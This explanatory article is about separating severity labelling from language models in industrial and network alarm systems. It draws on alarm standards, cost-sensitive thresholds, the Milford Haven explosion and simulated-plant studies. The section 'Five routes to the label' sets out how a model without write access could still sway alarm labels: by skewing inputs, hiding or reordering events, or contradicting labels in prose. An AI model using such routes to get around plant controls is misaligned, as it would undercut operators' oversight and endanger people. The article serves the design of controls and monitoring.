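# Keeping severity labels out of the language model's control in alarm and incident systems

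## What the classifier decides and what the language model writes

Alarm and incident systems monitor machines, computer networks or hospital wards and alert a person when something needs attention. Many grade each event by how severe its consequences could be, and the grade determines who is alerted and how fast they must respond. Developers have recently added language models to explain alarms to operators. In some of these systems, a trained classifier or a fixed rule sets the grade, and the language model orders and explains events but cannot change the grade. Other systems separate these roles less strictly, and some do not separate them at all.

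In this example with invented numbers, a pump bearing is running hot. A sensor reads 71 °C, and the reading is climbing by half a degree a minute. An anomaly detector compares the recent readings with the bearing's normal behaviour and produces an anomaly score, which measures how unusual they are. A severity classifier, a model trained on labelled past events, uses the score, the rate of rise and the pump's role in the plant to estimate an 8% probability that the event is critical. The plant has set its cut-off at 5%, so a rule records the class, or label, as "critical" before the language model runs. Software sorts the alarm list by class, and the language model proposes an order for the events in the top class. The language model then writes a sentence for the operator, "Bearing temperature on pump 4 is up 9 °C in 18 minutes at constant load, check lubrication."

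An anomaly score gives more warning on some machines than on others. *TPA-AD* (2026), a method for spotting anomalies in bearing recordings, gave one test bearing a score that climbed steadily and crossed the threshold early. Another bearing looked normal for most of its test, showed one brief pulse, and then had sustained high scores near the end. Even the good result slightly overstates the method's performance, because the threshold was the one that scored best in hindsight, and a live plant can't choose its threshold that way.

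### Anomaly, alarm, severity, urgency, priority

An anomaly is a reading or pattern that departs from normal behaviour, but it need not mean a fault. *Condition Monitoring with Machine Learning* (2025) sorts anomalies in wind-turbine data into types. In one type, a turbine makes no power in a good wind, typically because the operator scheduled the downtime.

The process industry's standards, ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682, define an alarm more narrowly, as a sound or visible signal to the operator about a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition that requires a timely response (exida, *Alarm Management*). A notice meant for a maintenance technician is therefore not an alarm. *A YANG Data Model for Alarm Management* (Vallin and Björklund, 2019), an internet standard for network equipment, likewise reserves the word for undesirable states that require corrective action. A false alarm is one that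 sounds when no response is needed.

Severity is how bad the consequences could be, and a severity class is one of a few ordered grades of it, such as low, high and critical. Urgency is how soon someone must act. The OPC Foundation, which maintains a standard for exchanging industrial data, reproduces the IEC 62682 term for this, "allowable response time". It is the longest an operator can take to act after the alarm and still avoid the consequence. *SafeGuard ASF* (2026), a design for an industrial patrol robot, estimates the time left before an overheating pipe reaches its temperature limit by dividing the degrees remaining by the rate of rise. With a limit of 95 °C, the pump's bearing, at 71 °C and rising 0.5 °C per minute, has (95 − 71) / 0.5 = 48 minutes if the rise stays linear. At twice the rate it would have 24 minutes, but the severity would be the same because a wrecked bearing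 would cost as much as before.

Alarm priority combines severity and urgency. EEMUA's *Alarm Priority*, from an association of engineering equipment users, defines it as "the ranking of alarms by severity and response time", and plants have their own rules for working it out. Usage varies across industries. In Vallin and Björklund's standard, a "major" severity calls for urgent action and a "critical" one for immediate action, so severity already includes urgency. Anyone who joins a network monitor to a plant's alarm list may therefore find that "critical" means different things in the two systems.

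### How the classifier learns its classes

A supervised classifier learns from past events that people have already graded. Each event becomes a row of measurements (temperature, rate of rise, load, vibration) with its recorded class. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the probabilities it assigns fit the recorded classes as closely as possible, and the developer then checks it on events held back from training. *A Survey of AIOps in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), which covers the use of AI in running software systems, notes that traditional failure classifiers need their categories defined in advance and train only on those. Unless the designers let the classifier abstain, it assigns any kind of failure that nobody has labelled to one of the existing classes.

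Rare classes cause a different problem. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, observed that when all classes but one are rare, a standard decision-tree program called C4.5 often prunes its tree down to a single node that assigns every example to the common class. If one event in 100 is critical, such a classifier is right 99% of the time, but its recall on the critical class (the share of critical events it labels critical) is zero.

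### The label as a decision about costs

A probability is not yet a label. Let p be the probability that an event is critical, C_false the cost of calling it critical when it isn't, and C_miss the cost of not calling it critical when it is. The label "critical" then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and any milder label has an expected cost of p × C_miss. "Critical" is the cheaper choice when

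p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the threshold in this form and credits the reasoning to Elkan. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. The classifier's 8% estimate for the pump is above that, so the event counts as critical, even though it has an estimated 92% chance of being milder. Across 100 such events, calling them all critical would produce 92 false alarms, while calling none of them critical would produce 8 misses, which are as bad as 152 false alarms. Elkan said the essence of the matter is that it can be right to act as if one class is true when another is more probable.

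The costs are easy to miscount. Suppose a callout costs $1,000 and prevents a bearing failure that would cost $20,000. The plant pays for the callout whether or not the bearing is failing, so a false alarm costs $1,000 more than no alarm, and a miss costs $19,000 more than a correct alarm. The ratio in the formula should therefore be 19 to 1, not 20 to 1. Elkan found costs measured from inconsistent baselines in the published cost table of a German credit dataset.

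Standard learning methods aim for accuracy, which amounts to setting the threshold at 50% and treating a miss as no worse than a false alarm. A team that never discusses the threshold gets this default, which is probably a bad choice for most alarms. The engineer who trains the classifier can estimate p but has no special knowledge of how bad a ruined pump or a callout at three in the morning would be, so the natural person to set the threshold is whoever is responsible for both.

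Published systems treat the threshold as a choice. In *Detect First, Explain Later*, a paper on detecting attacks on industrial control systems, Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas (2026) describe their threshold as a calibrated boundary that balances false alarms against missed detections, rather than something a model learns. *From Noise to Signal* (2026), a study of language models that read security logs, graded its test scenarios from 0 to 5 and counted grade 2 and above as anomalies to reduce misses. Of its 24 borderline scenarios, 20 were grade 2, so raising the threshold by one grade would have classified all 20 as normal behaviour.

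The formula also needs p to be an actual probability. *To do or not to do* (2021), on cost-sensitive decisions, warns that scores that only rank cases are not enough. Developers sometimes train a classifier on a set enriched with the rare class, which inflates its output for that class. Suppose half the training events were critical, but only one in 100 is critical at the plant. Elkan's correction for a changed base rate then turns a classifier output of 84% into a true probability of about 5%. An engineer who applies the 5% threshold to the raw output will give the operators far too many false alarms.

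With three or more classes, the classifier replaces the single threshold with a table that lists a loss for every pairing of assigned and true class. It then assigns the label with the lowest expected loss.

### Why generated text differs in kind

A classifier with frozen parameters gives the same probability whenever it gets the same readings. It can still be wrong, but its errors repeat, so an engineer can find them. Fixed rules are also repeatable, but they can be crude. Hu, Marandi and Modarres (2026), in *DML–LLM Hybrid Architecture for Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Sensor-Rich Industrial Systems*, give the example of a temperature of 79.9 °C that fails a limit of 80.0 °C outright.

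A language model builds its text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each candidate and the software draws one, so the same question can bring different answers. Engineers can set the "temperature", which controls how random the draw is, to zero, so that the software always takes the most likely token. In principle that ends the variation, but commercial services still give varying answers, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains. *GYROval* (2026) recounts the lab's test on a large open model, in which 1,000 runs at temperature zero produced 80 different completions. The variation came from the way servers batch requests, and all 1,000 runs agreed once the lab used software that removed the effect. Settings that enforce identical answers reduce a server's throughput by roughly a third, and hosted services don't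 guarantee such consistency. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the graphics processors can also change the responses.

A model's label can stay the same even when its text changes, though. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025) had three language models sort survey answers into categories twice, both times at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. One model reproduced its classifications exactly, and the other two closely matched their first results. So rerunning a model on the same input probably changes few labels, most likely those near a boundary between categories.

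Changes in wording look more dangerous. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) tested gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and found that the share of distinct outputs was about 0.24 on exact repeats and 0.57 when the inputs changed slightly. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), which uses a language model to grade job tasks by their exposure to automation, reworded its instructions three times while keeping every numeric threshold and rule. Agreement with the original exposed-or-not label fell to between 84.3% and 88.7%. Most disagreements were between neighbouring grades, but even a one-grade change matters in an alarm system where the callout depends on the step from high to critical.

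The wording of the event also matters. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) rewrote medical cases and kept only the rewrites that left the clinicians' majority verdict unchanged. The accuracy of the language models' triage advice still dropped, by 14.2 percentage points for DeepSeek and by only 1.3 for MedGemma, a medical model. The gap suggests that the choice of model makes a large difference, though even MedGemma lost some accuracy.

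*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns that suppliers make unannounced changes behind their commercial interfaces, which alter the models' outputs. Retraining a classifier changes labels too, but the plant chooses when to do it and can test the new version on recorded events first. A plant that hosts its own frozen language model has much of the same control.

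### Five routes to the label

A language model with no access to the severity field can still influence the label, or the label's effects, in five ways.

1. Writing the field. The software stores the language model's output as the severity class, or gives the model a tool that overwrites the class. Vallin and Björklund's standard has a different arrangement: severity is a read-only field under the control of the monitoring instrumentation, and operators record their own view in a separate entry.

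2. Supplying the classifier's inputs. In Hu and colleagues' design a deterministic logic carries the diagnosis, but a language model interprets the logs and notes that feed into it. If it misreads a note, the result can change without anyone touching the logic.

3. Reordering or hiding events. IEC 62682 has separate terms for sorting, filtering and suppressing alarms, and any of them can leave a critical label intact on an event that nobody sees in time. *A Topology-Aware, Memory-Centric Architecture that Separates Root-Cause Derivation from Root-Cause Explanation* (2026) describes a monitor that learns to silence a harmless nightly batch job and brings it back if its measurements spike or drift. Statistical rules do the silencing there. A language model in the same role would have the same power over what operators see.

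4. Contradicting the label in prose. An operator who reads "critical" above a sentence blaming a faulty sensor may well wait until morning. In *Uncertainty-Aware Sequential Decision Rules for Event-Triggered LLM Invocation in Streaming Systems* (2026) the language model's diagnoses state a severity of their own, and the evaluation includes a programmed check that it fits the anomaly level.

5. Feeding later training data. Operators who have read a reassuring explanation may record a lower class when they close the event, and the next classifier learns from that record. Language models can also revise labels directly. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) ran five language-model agents over each of 1,047 test cases in a medical-calculation benchmark and marked a label as a likely error only if at least four of them agreed. Physicians reviewed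 selected cases, and a separate group of agents recomputed answers without seeing the original label, so that it could not anchor them.

A write permission on the database blocks only the direct edit, so the other routes need controls of their own.

### Four positions

Designers disagree about how much influence to give the language model. Kampourakis and colleagues take an explain-only position, in which the language model receives the detector's findings but cannot influence the detection. Under a review flag, the language model can mark a label as doubtful for a person to check, but the label stands. The *Topology-Aware* architecture does something similar for causes. It has the model confirm a root cause that other software has already derived, or challenge it if the signals disagree. In a shared vote, the language model's judgement counts towards the decision alongside fixed rules or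 a classifier. *Systematic Integration of Digital Twins and Constrained LLMs* (2026) combines the two in this way to detect attacks on industrial plants. Some designs make the language model the classifier. In *Prescriptive Agents based on RAG for Automated Maintenance (PARAM)* (2025), a fine-tuned language model assesses both the type and the severity of bearing faults.

The main reason to let a language model do more than explain is that it can read maintenance notes and may cope with events that have no labelled history. The drawbacks are the instability described above and some evidence that language models tend to underrate severity. In *PhysDox* (2026), language models graded plans for body-sensor studies as valid, slightly flawed or fatally flawed. They missed 20.2% of the fatally flawed plans, and graded most of those (14.9% of all fatally flawed plans) as slightly flawed. The rate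 may not carry over to alarms, but underrating severity is the more serious error when a miss counts 19 times as much as a false alarm.

A system can also combine these positions. *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (2026) uses one call to a language model to label network traffic normal or critical, and a second call to the same model, with a different prompt, to audit that label. The second call may not change the label, so it is restricted much as it would be in an explain-only system. But the label still comes from a language model, so whoever runs the system has to monitor the wording of the first prompt and any change to the model.

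## How process plants set alarm priorities and control changes to them

Process plants set an alarm's priority long before the alarm sounds, and they require a review before anyone changes it. Both practices developed because plants had too many alarms. On the wired panels of older control rooms, each alarm took up space and cabling, so a new one often displaced an old one. Digital control systems let installers add an alarm by typing in a value, and installers began routinely setting alarms at 20% and 80% of an instrument's range.

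ISA, the International Society of Automation, published ISA-18.2 in 2009. The standard organizes alarm work as a lifecycle, from a written alarm philosophy through design and operation to audit. An international version, IEC 62682, followed in late 2014. *Revised ISA alarm management standard approved by ANSI* (2016) announced an edition with stronger requirements for the alarm functions of control systems. The second edition of the international standard, IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), covers every alarm that reaches the operator through the control system, whether from an ordinary controller, a packaged machine or a safety system. This would presumably include an alarm that a language model raised or regraded on the same screen.

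### Giving one alarm its priority

The standards use the term "rationalisation" for the review of each alarm. In this invented example, a refinery has a drum that catches liquid from waste gas before it reaches the flare, the stack where the refinery burns the gas. An engineer proposes an alarm for when the drum is 70% full. A team that typically includes an operator, a process engineer and a control engineer then reviews the proposal.

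The team first asks whether the proposed alarm on the drum's level meets the standards' definition of an alarm, and in particular whether the operator could respond in time. Here the operator can start a second pump to empty the drum, which takes five minutes. If the only response were to note the level, the team would send the message to a log instead.

Next the team writes down what would happen if nobody responded to the alarm. The drum would overfill and liquid would surge into the flare line, which could break and start a fire. Teams try to consider only the direct consequence of missing the alarm, because almost any alarm could lead to a disaster if enough other things also failed. A team that counted those further failures would rate every alarm high.

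The team also needs to know how much time is available. At the fastest filling rate they consider credible, 2% a minute, the drum goes from 70% to full in (100 − 70) / 2 = 15 minutes. This is a design figure, so it stays the same even when the drum fills more slowly.

They can then read the priority from a matrix that the plant agreed on beforehand. Plants draw up their own, and a small one might look like this:

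| Consequence if nobody acts | More than 30 minutes to respond | 10 to 30 minutes | Less than 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor: loss under $10,000 | Low | Low | Medium |
| Serious: loss of $10,000 to $500,000 | Low | Medium | High |
| Severe: larger loss or possible injury | Medium | High | High |

The drum alarm gets a high priority because someone could be injured and the operator has 15 minutes to respond. If the team had set the alarm at 35% full, the operator would have had 32.5 minutes and the priority would have been medium, though the alarm would probably have sounded more often in normal running. The team still makes many judgements about consequences and filling rates, but it has to state them to use the matrix, so someone else can check them later.

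The team enters the result in the master alarm database, along with the alarm point, priority, likely causes, consequence, operator's action and time allowed. Engineers configure the control system from this database. They can also compare the running settings with it from time to time to find any that someone has secretly changed.

Later changes go through management of change. Suppose the drum alarm sounds too often and a shift supervisor asks to move it to 85%. The supervisor must give a technical reason, a reviewer assesses the effect on safety and operating procedures, and an authorised person approves or refuses the request. If the change is temporary, the approval includes its duration. After approval, the plant tells the operators and updates the database.

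In this case the time to respond would fall from 15 minutes to 7.5. The priority would stay high because the matrix has no higher grade. But starting the pump takes five minutes, so the operator would have only 2.5 minutes to notice the alarm and decide what to do. A reviewer who looked only at the priority would miss this, which is a good reason to record the response time next to it.

### How many alarms can be high

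For a plant with three priorities, the standards and EEMUA 191, the alarm guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, suggest roughly 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high. These are targets for the whole set of alarms, and using a priority matrix doesn't guarantee that a plant will meet them. A plant that finds 40% of its alarms in the top priority should suspect a problem with its matrix or with how its teams describe consequences.

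Under the same guidance, a long-run average of about one alarm every ten minutes is acceptable for one operator, and about two every ten minutes is the most an operator can manage. More than ten in ten minutes counts as an alarm flood.

The distribution matters most in a flood. If 200 alarms sound and 5% of them are high, the operator can start with 10. If 80% are high, the operator has 160 to start with and is little better off than with no priorities. A team that grades alarms one at a time can easily give too many of them high priority, because a higher grade always looks like the cautious choice for each alarm, but it makes the other alarms' priorities less useful. The threshold formula for severity labels also ignores this effect. It treats the cost of a false alarm, C_false, as fixed, but one more unnecessary "critical" does far more harm to an operator who already has 50 of them.

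### The Milford Haven explosion

On 24 July 1994 a lightning storm disrupted Texaco's refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. About five hours later, some 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. The explosion and fires injured 26 people and caused about £48 million in damage.

A control valve had stuck shut while the control system showed it as open. Liquid built up behind the valve, escaped into the flare system and overfilled the drum there. A corroded pipe downstream of the drum then failed. The refinery had earlier changed how it emptied this drum, which reduced its capacity to remove liquid in an emergency.

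According to the official investigation report of 1997, the two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion. That is about 250 in ten minutes, when ten is enough to count as the start of a flood. The great majority of the unit's alarms were high priority, even though many only conveyed information, so the priorities barely helped the operators find the alarms about the drum.

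*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, lists causes besides the alarms, including the faulty valve, poor maintenance, screens that gave no overview of the process, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. Better alarm priorities would not have opened the valve, but they might have helped the operators notice the rising level in the drum while there was still time to shut the unit down.

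HSE's list also includes the plant modification, which the refinery made without assessing its possible consequences. IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional institution, says in its summary of the accident that plants should limit alarms to a number the operator can effectively monitor and put every modification through a formal hazard analysis, even one made in an emergency.

### Changing a priority while the plant runs

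A language model that rewrites alarm priorities during operation changes the alarm system without the review that management of change requires. Suppose it reads a week-old maintenance note about a faulty level sensor and moves the drum alarm from high to low. The new priority could be right, but nobody has checked whether a technician has since replaced the sensor, and the database still lists the alarm as high because someone could be injured. The next comparison of the control system with the database would reveal the change if the model altered the control system's own setting, but not if it altered only the list on the operator's screen.

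Plants already change alarms during operation, and someone could cite this in favour of giving the language model control of severity labels. In state-based alarming, the control system switches alarm settings when the plant moves from one operating state to another. For example, the system suppresses a low-flow alarm once the operator has stopped the pump, because the alarm is useful only while the pump runs. Operators can also shelve an alarm, which means hiding it for a limited time, for example when a loose connection keeps setting it off.

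This is a fair reply, and it rules out any simple objection to run-time changes, but both practices come with controls. For state-based alarming, engineers define each state, the signals that identify it and its settings. Before the switching logic goes live, the team rationalises the settings, tests the logic and gets approval through management of change. The event log then records each switch.

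Operators decide in the moment whether to shelve an alarm, so plants constrain shelving differently. The alarm philosophy specifies which alarms operators may shelve and which need a supervisor's approval. The system displays a list of shelved alarms, logs who shelved each one and when, and restores each alarm when its time runs out. Taking an alarm out of service for repair normally requires separate authorisation and, if the alarm is important enough, another way to monitor the condition.

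A language model doesn't fit well into either state-based alarming or operator shelving. Engineers could restrict it to settings the team has already approved, as in state-based alarming, but they couldn't list in advance the conditions under which it would switch between those settings. It is more like an operator who shelves an alarm, since both use judgement, but the operator is trained on that plant and can be held responsible.

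One compromise is to let the model propose shelving an alarm to an operator, with a reason, which would leave the approval and logging steps unchanged. Allowing the model only to raise priorities would at least stop it from downgrading the drum alarm, but if it raised them freely, it could recreate the Milford Haven distribution. If a plant let the model change priorities itself, the log would also need to record the model's version and input text, or nobody could later reconstruct why a priority changed.

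### Language models that read alarms in simulated plants

Two simulation studies from 2026 gave language models a good deal of authority over a chemical process but not over its alarm settings. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) simulated a plant with 22 alarms, which makes acetone from isopropanol. Alarms for failed pumps have priority 1, other process alarms have priority 1 or 2, and product-quality alarms have priority 3. Each alarm has a fixed threshold and hysteresis, a gap between the reading that sets it off and the reading that clears it. With a gap of 3%, the drum alarm would sound at 70% and clear below 67%, so a level hovering around 70% wouldn't repeatedly set it off and clear it.

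The language model operates one level above the ordinary controllers. It can change the targets of eight control loops within set ranges, change the feed rate, start a standby pump, and request auxiliary operations such as emergency cooling. It can also acknowledge alarms and request a reset of certain safety interlocks, the automatic protections that override the controls when a reading crosses a threshold. It can't change those thresholds or bypass the interlocks through the interface, and none of its commands edits an alarm's limit or priority.

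The software in this design uses the fixed priorities to decide when to consult the model and to check its proposals. In one version of the experiment, after the first decision on a fault, the software consults the model again only when a new priority-1 alarm occurs or a pump fails. One of the checks simulates the next 30 minutes, and a proposal counts as a full recovery only if it causes no new alarm of priority 1 or 2. A model that could edit priorities could therefore affect both when it is consulted and whether its proposals pass.

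*Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) uses the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant. The software consults the language model after a new alarm or at a periodic check, up to 12 times per episode. Instead of raw measurements, the model receives a summary that lists the active alarms and their ages, each reading's distance from its limit, and the time left before it reaches that limit at the current trend. If the trend is smaller than its statistical error, the summary lists the reading as stable and gives no time.

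During an alarm flood, the software shortens the summary it gives the model by cutting information in a fixed order of priority tiers. These tiers may differ from the plant's alarm priorities, and the model does not choose what is cut. If the designers put something important in a low tier, the model will analyze the flood without it.

The model answers with a diagnosis and one action. It can move one of nine controller targets within limits, switch on one of two protective control schemes that engineers built in advance, run one of four pre-audited procedures such as a 25% production cut, do nothing, or order a shutdown. It can't operate valves directly. A programmed validator checks the size and frequency of changes. For new targets and protective schemes, it also simulates the next six hours and rejects, for example, an action that would set off an automatic shutdown when doing nothing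 would not. The model may revise a rejected proposal once.

#### What happened within those limits

In Alhazmi's study, the ordinary controllers alone kept the plant within its safety limits in 24 of 39 episodes (13 scenarios, each run three times with different measurement noise). With Claude Sonnet 5, a model from Anthropic, at its high reasoning setting, the plant stayed within them in all 39. It also stayed within them in all 39 with the conventional advanced controls used for comparison. Even if the episodes were independent, a perfect score would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 7%.

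A simple table of alarm-response rules, working through the same interface and validator, kept the plant running as well as the model did, but the model was better at explaining what had gone wrong. It identified the right cause in all 15 episodes that the ordinary controllers could not survive, while the rule table did so in only 2. The scoring was generous, since an episode counted as correct if any of the model's successive diagnoses was right. Still, the result gives some support for having fixed logic decide and a language model explain.

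Vyas and Mercangöz ran 20 fault scenarios, 18 of which stopped the plant when nobody intervened. They tried four language models with several ways of checking proposals. In the event-driven version of the experiment, the plant stopped in 5 to 8 scenarios with GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B, and checking made little consistent difference. Checking mattered more for Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model. The plant stopped in 13 scenarios without a check, in 15 when a second call to the same model reviewed the proposals, and in 7 when fixed rules checked authority, evidence and procedure. The setups differed in other ways too, and each ran only once per scenario, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the rules.

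The simulated plant also paused while the models worked. With one combination of model and check, a decision took an average of 405 seconds, or nearly seven minutes, which would use up most of the 7.5 minutes left by the drum alarm at 85%. Alhazmi built in a three-minute delay before each action took effect.

Models restricted to permitted actions could still do harm. In one of Vyas and Mercangöz's scenarios, an unchecked model lowered the level target for a leaking drum, which drained it faster. The plant stopped after about 23 minutes, compared with 46 when nobody intervened. Across all of Alhazmi's models, three of 156 episodes ended in a trip, and none of the three involved an action that the validator had rejected. In one, GLM-5.2 misdiagnosed a disturbance that would have corrected itself as a compound fault, and its series of individually acceptable adjustments drained a vessel. The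 models acted in 42 of the 60 episodes that called for no action, but this caused a trip only in that one.

Alhazmi also removed the validator and again got 39 out of 39. He concludes that the good decisions were the model's own. This was a mild test because it used only the strongest configuration, in which the validator had rejected just three proposals, all at or slightly beyond the fixed limits. Alhazmi did not run GLM-5.2, which had 27 rejections, without the validator. The restricted list of actions also stayed in place, so the result is weak evidence about a model with wider powers.

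Changing the summary had a larger effect than removing the validator. The summary at first listed production targets next to the measured values without stating the difference. In one scenario the operators had asked for a different product mix, and in all three runs the model did nothing while the product stayed 13.6 percentage points off target. After Alhazmi added the difference as a separate entry, the model corrected the mix in all three runs, although neither the model nor its permitted actions had changed. A plant using such a system would therefore have reason to put the summary under management of change, along with the alarm settings.

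## An industrial attack detector whose alarms are explained afterwards

The language models in the simulated chemical plants could act on the process, but Kampourakis and colleagues give theirs much less to do. Their detector looks for attacks on industrial control systems, such as a falsified sensor reading, and fixed rules decide whether it raises an alarm. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, then explains what the detector found, and nothing it writes goes back into the detector. The only labels are alarm and no alarm. The detector doesn't grade severity or learn from labelled events, so the study is evidence about keeping a language model away from a label, not about how well a trained severity classifier would work.

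### From sensor readings to an alarm

The detector is a digital twin, a software model that runs alongside the plant. It consists of constraints that engineers derive from piping diagrams, control logic and existing alarm rules. For example, the flow into a tank should match the change in its level, and opening a valve should increase the flow. Other constraints limit a reading's range or how fast it can change. Each constraint produces a violation score, which measures how far the current readings are from satisfying it.

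In this invented example, water flows into a tank at 10 m³ an hour with the outlet shut, but the level sensor shows a rise of only 3 m³ an hour. If the score is the missing share of the expected rise, it is 0.7. The valve constraint scores 0.2 and the others score zero. The twin keeps only the highest score at each time step, here 0.7, and then takes the highest of those over a 30-step window. It raises an alarm when

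highest score in the window ≥ alarm threshold

Kampourakis and colleagues tested the detector on HAI, recordings from an industrial control system with labelled attacks, and on BATADAL, which covers a water distribution network. They used only recordings of normal operation to set the alarm threshold, aiming for a false-positive rate of 0.5%, and arrived at about 0.60 for HAI and 0.25 for BATADAL. The tank would set off an alarm at either threshold. Further rules keep an alarm on until the score falls well below the threshold, join alarms separated by short gaps, and discard any shorter than a minimum of five to eight steps.

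The language model receives a structured summary instead of the raw readings, listing the violated constraints by number, how long each violation has lasted and which parts of the process it affects. The model returns a confidence estimate, an explanation that cites the constraint numbers and, where it can infer one, the stage of the attack. The detector gives the operator no severity grade, so the operator may well treat the attack stage as one. The language model would then be grading severity in practice without changing the label.

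### Results with and without the language model

Kampourakis and colleagues ran the detector with and without the language model. They measured precision (the share of flagged windows that contain an attack), recall (the share of attack windows that the detector flags) and event recall (the share of attacks that it flags at any point). On HAI, precision was 0.237 without the language model and 0.236 with it, recall was 0.449 without it and 0.447 with it, and event recall was 0.655 in both versions. On BATADAL, precision was 0.129, recall was 0.247 and event recall was 0.600 in both versions.

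The paper calls the HAI results nearly identical and says they confirm that the language model doesn't affect detection. But a deterministic detector should give identical figures on the same recordings with the same settings, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Rounding can't account for it, because recall fell by more than 0.001, so the two versions must have treated at least one attack window in 1,000 differently.

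The most likely cause is that the settings changed between runs. The researchers give ranges for several settings, and another result suggests that they ran the full system on HAI more than once. Its precision on individual files was between 0.339 and 0.852. Precision over all the files together is a weighted average of those figures, so it can't be as low as 0.236 unless the two results come from different runs. A programming error could also have let the language-model step affect the count. A replay test that compares the two versions window by window would settle the question and show whether the equal BATADAL totals hide changes that cancel out.

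An exact match is reasonable to expect. *X-StrGNN*, the explainer in *Amortised Post-Hoc Explanation with Exact Preservation for Dynamic Graph Anomaly Detectors* (2026), is not a language model, but it also explains a detector's output from outside the detector. Adding it left the detector's AUC, a measure of how well its scores separate anomalies from normal cases, unchanged to four decimal places.

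The study's account of what decides an alarm has another gap. Without its memory of earlier time steps, the detector caught no attacks on either dataset, and Kampourakis and colleagues conclude that memory works by accumulating weak evidence. The published formula can't do that because it takes the maximum score, and the maximum of thirty scores of 0.5 is still 0.5. Perhaps the attacks caused brief spikes, which the minimum-length rule discarded until the 30-step window stretched them out. Or the memory may feed into the score in a way that the formula omits. Verifying that the language model has no influence on the alarm would require the complete formula.

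### What the language model's vote was worth

The same three researchers had earlier let a language model influence the alarm. In *Systematic Integration of Digital Twins and Constrained LLMs*, fixed rules checked for four patterns of attack on a water treatment plant, and the software used the language model only when no rule matched. The software rejected physically impossible answers from the model and smoothed the combined result by majority vote over neighbouring windows.

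With either of two language models, that design caught all four test attacks and raised no false alarms over 1,400 time steps. But the researchers had tuned the rules to those same four attacks, so the language model may have decided very little. They write that the model was not the main driver of detection.

Taking away the language model's vote therefore probably did little harm. *Exploring LLM-based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis* (2025) gives some support for this, since most language models in it did no better than simple rule-based baselines at detecting anomalies. A vote would be most useful for attacks that the rules miss, but neither of the two attack-detection studies measured how often a language model would catch them. In the explain-only design, the model can't help with those attacks because its input comes entirely from the constraints.

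### Alarms without an explanation

The software calls GPT-5-mini only when the window score reaches a separate explanation threshold. Kampourakis and colleagues specify that this threshold should be no higher than the alarm threshold, but they set it at 0.60 for both datasets. On BATADAL, where alarms start at 0.25, an alarm whose score stays below 0.60 gets no explanation. If the level in the example tank rose by 6 m³ an hour instead of 10, the score would be 0.4, enough for an alarm but not an explanation. The researchers don't report how many alarms this affected.

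To limit cost, the software waits at least 60 time steps between calls to the language model and makes no more than 20 per file, so in a burst of alarms some would go unexplained just when the operator is busiest. An operator might also assume that an alarm without an explanation is minor. A simple remedy would be to write a fixed sentence for each constraint, such as "inflow does not match the change in level", and display it whenever the language model doesn't run.

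The design permits an explanation threshold below the alarm threshold. With that setting, the language model would comment on events that had not raised an alarm, and operators would presumably treat its comments as warnings. The plant would then have a second set of alarms that no rationalisation team had reviewed.

### False alarms and missed attacks

In the abstract, the researchers compare the constraint-based detector's 4 false alarms on HAI with 328 for Isolation Forest, a standard method that flags readings that are easy to separate from the rest. But the 4 is an average over five files, which had 0, 5, 9, 2 and 4 false alarms, or 20 in all. The 328 appears to be a total, since the researchers write that Isolation Forest produced more than 300 across all files. If so, Isolation Forest raised about 16 times as many false alarms as the constraint-based detector, not the 82 times implied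 by comparing 328 with 4. The table also includes an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce normal readings and flags those it reproduces badly.

| Data | Detector | Event recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAI | Constraint-based | 0.566 (mean of five files) | 20 |
| HAI | Isolation Forest | 0.980 | 328 |
| HAI | Autoencoder | 1.000 | 723 |
| BATADAL | Constraint-based | 0.600 | 21 |
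| BATADAL | Isolation Forest | 1.000 | 127 |
| BATADAL | Autoencoder | 0.600 | 2 |

A sixteenfold reduction is still large, but the constraint-based detector missed over 40% of the attacks in an average HAI file, while Isolation Forest missed 2% overall. Whether the reduction justifies the extra misses depends on how much harm a missed attack does. A fairer comparison would adjust the thresholds until each method caught the same share of attacks. On BATADAL, the autoencoder and the constraint-based detector happened to catch the same share. The autoencoder had 2 false alarms there and the constraint-based detector had 21, although the autoencoder flagged less of each attack.

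The constraint-based detector is also slow, with an average delay of 77 time steps on HAI. Kampourakis and colleagues recommend using it as a first line of monitoring and adding faster protection in plants that need it.

### The quality of the explanations

Kampourakis and colleagues judged the explanations qualitatively and did not score them. They found the explanations generally consistent with the evidence, with lower confidence when the evidence was weak. They point out that there are no datasets with labelled attack stages to score the explanations against.

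In their one printed example, the model cites two mismatches, one between flow and tank level and one between a valve's state and its effect, and suggests a "potential integrity attack affecting process control". An operator can use the constraint numbers to check that both violations occurred. Software could do this automatically, but the researchers leave that to future work. Such a check would catch an invented violation but not a wrong conclusion. For example, the control valve at Milford Haven, which was stuck shut while the screen showed it open, could have produced much the same violations without an attacker.

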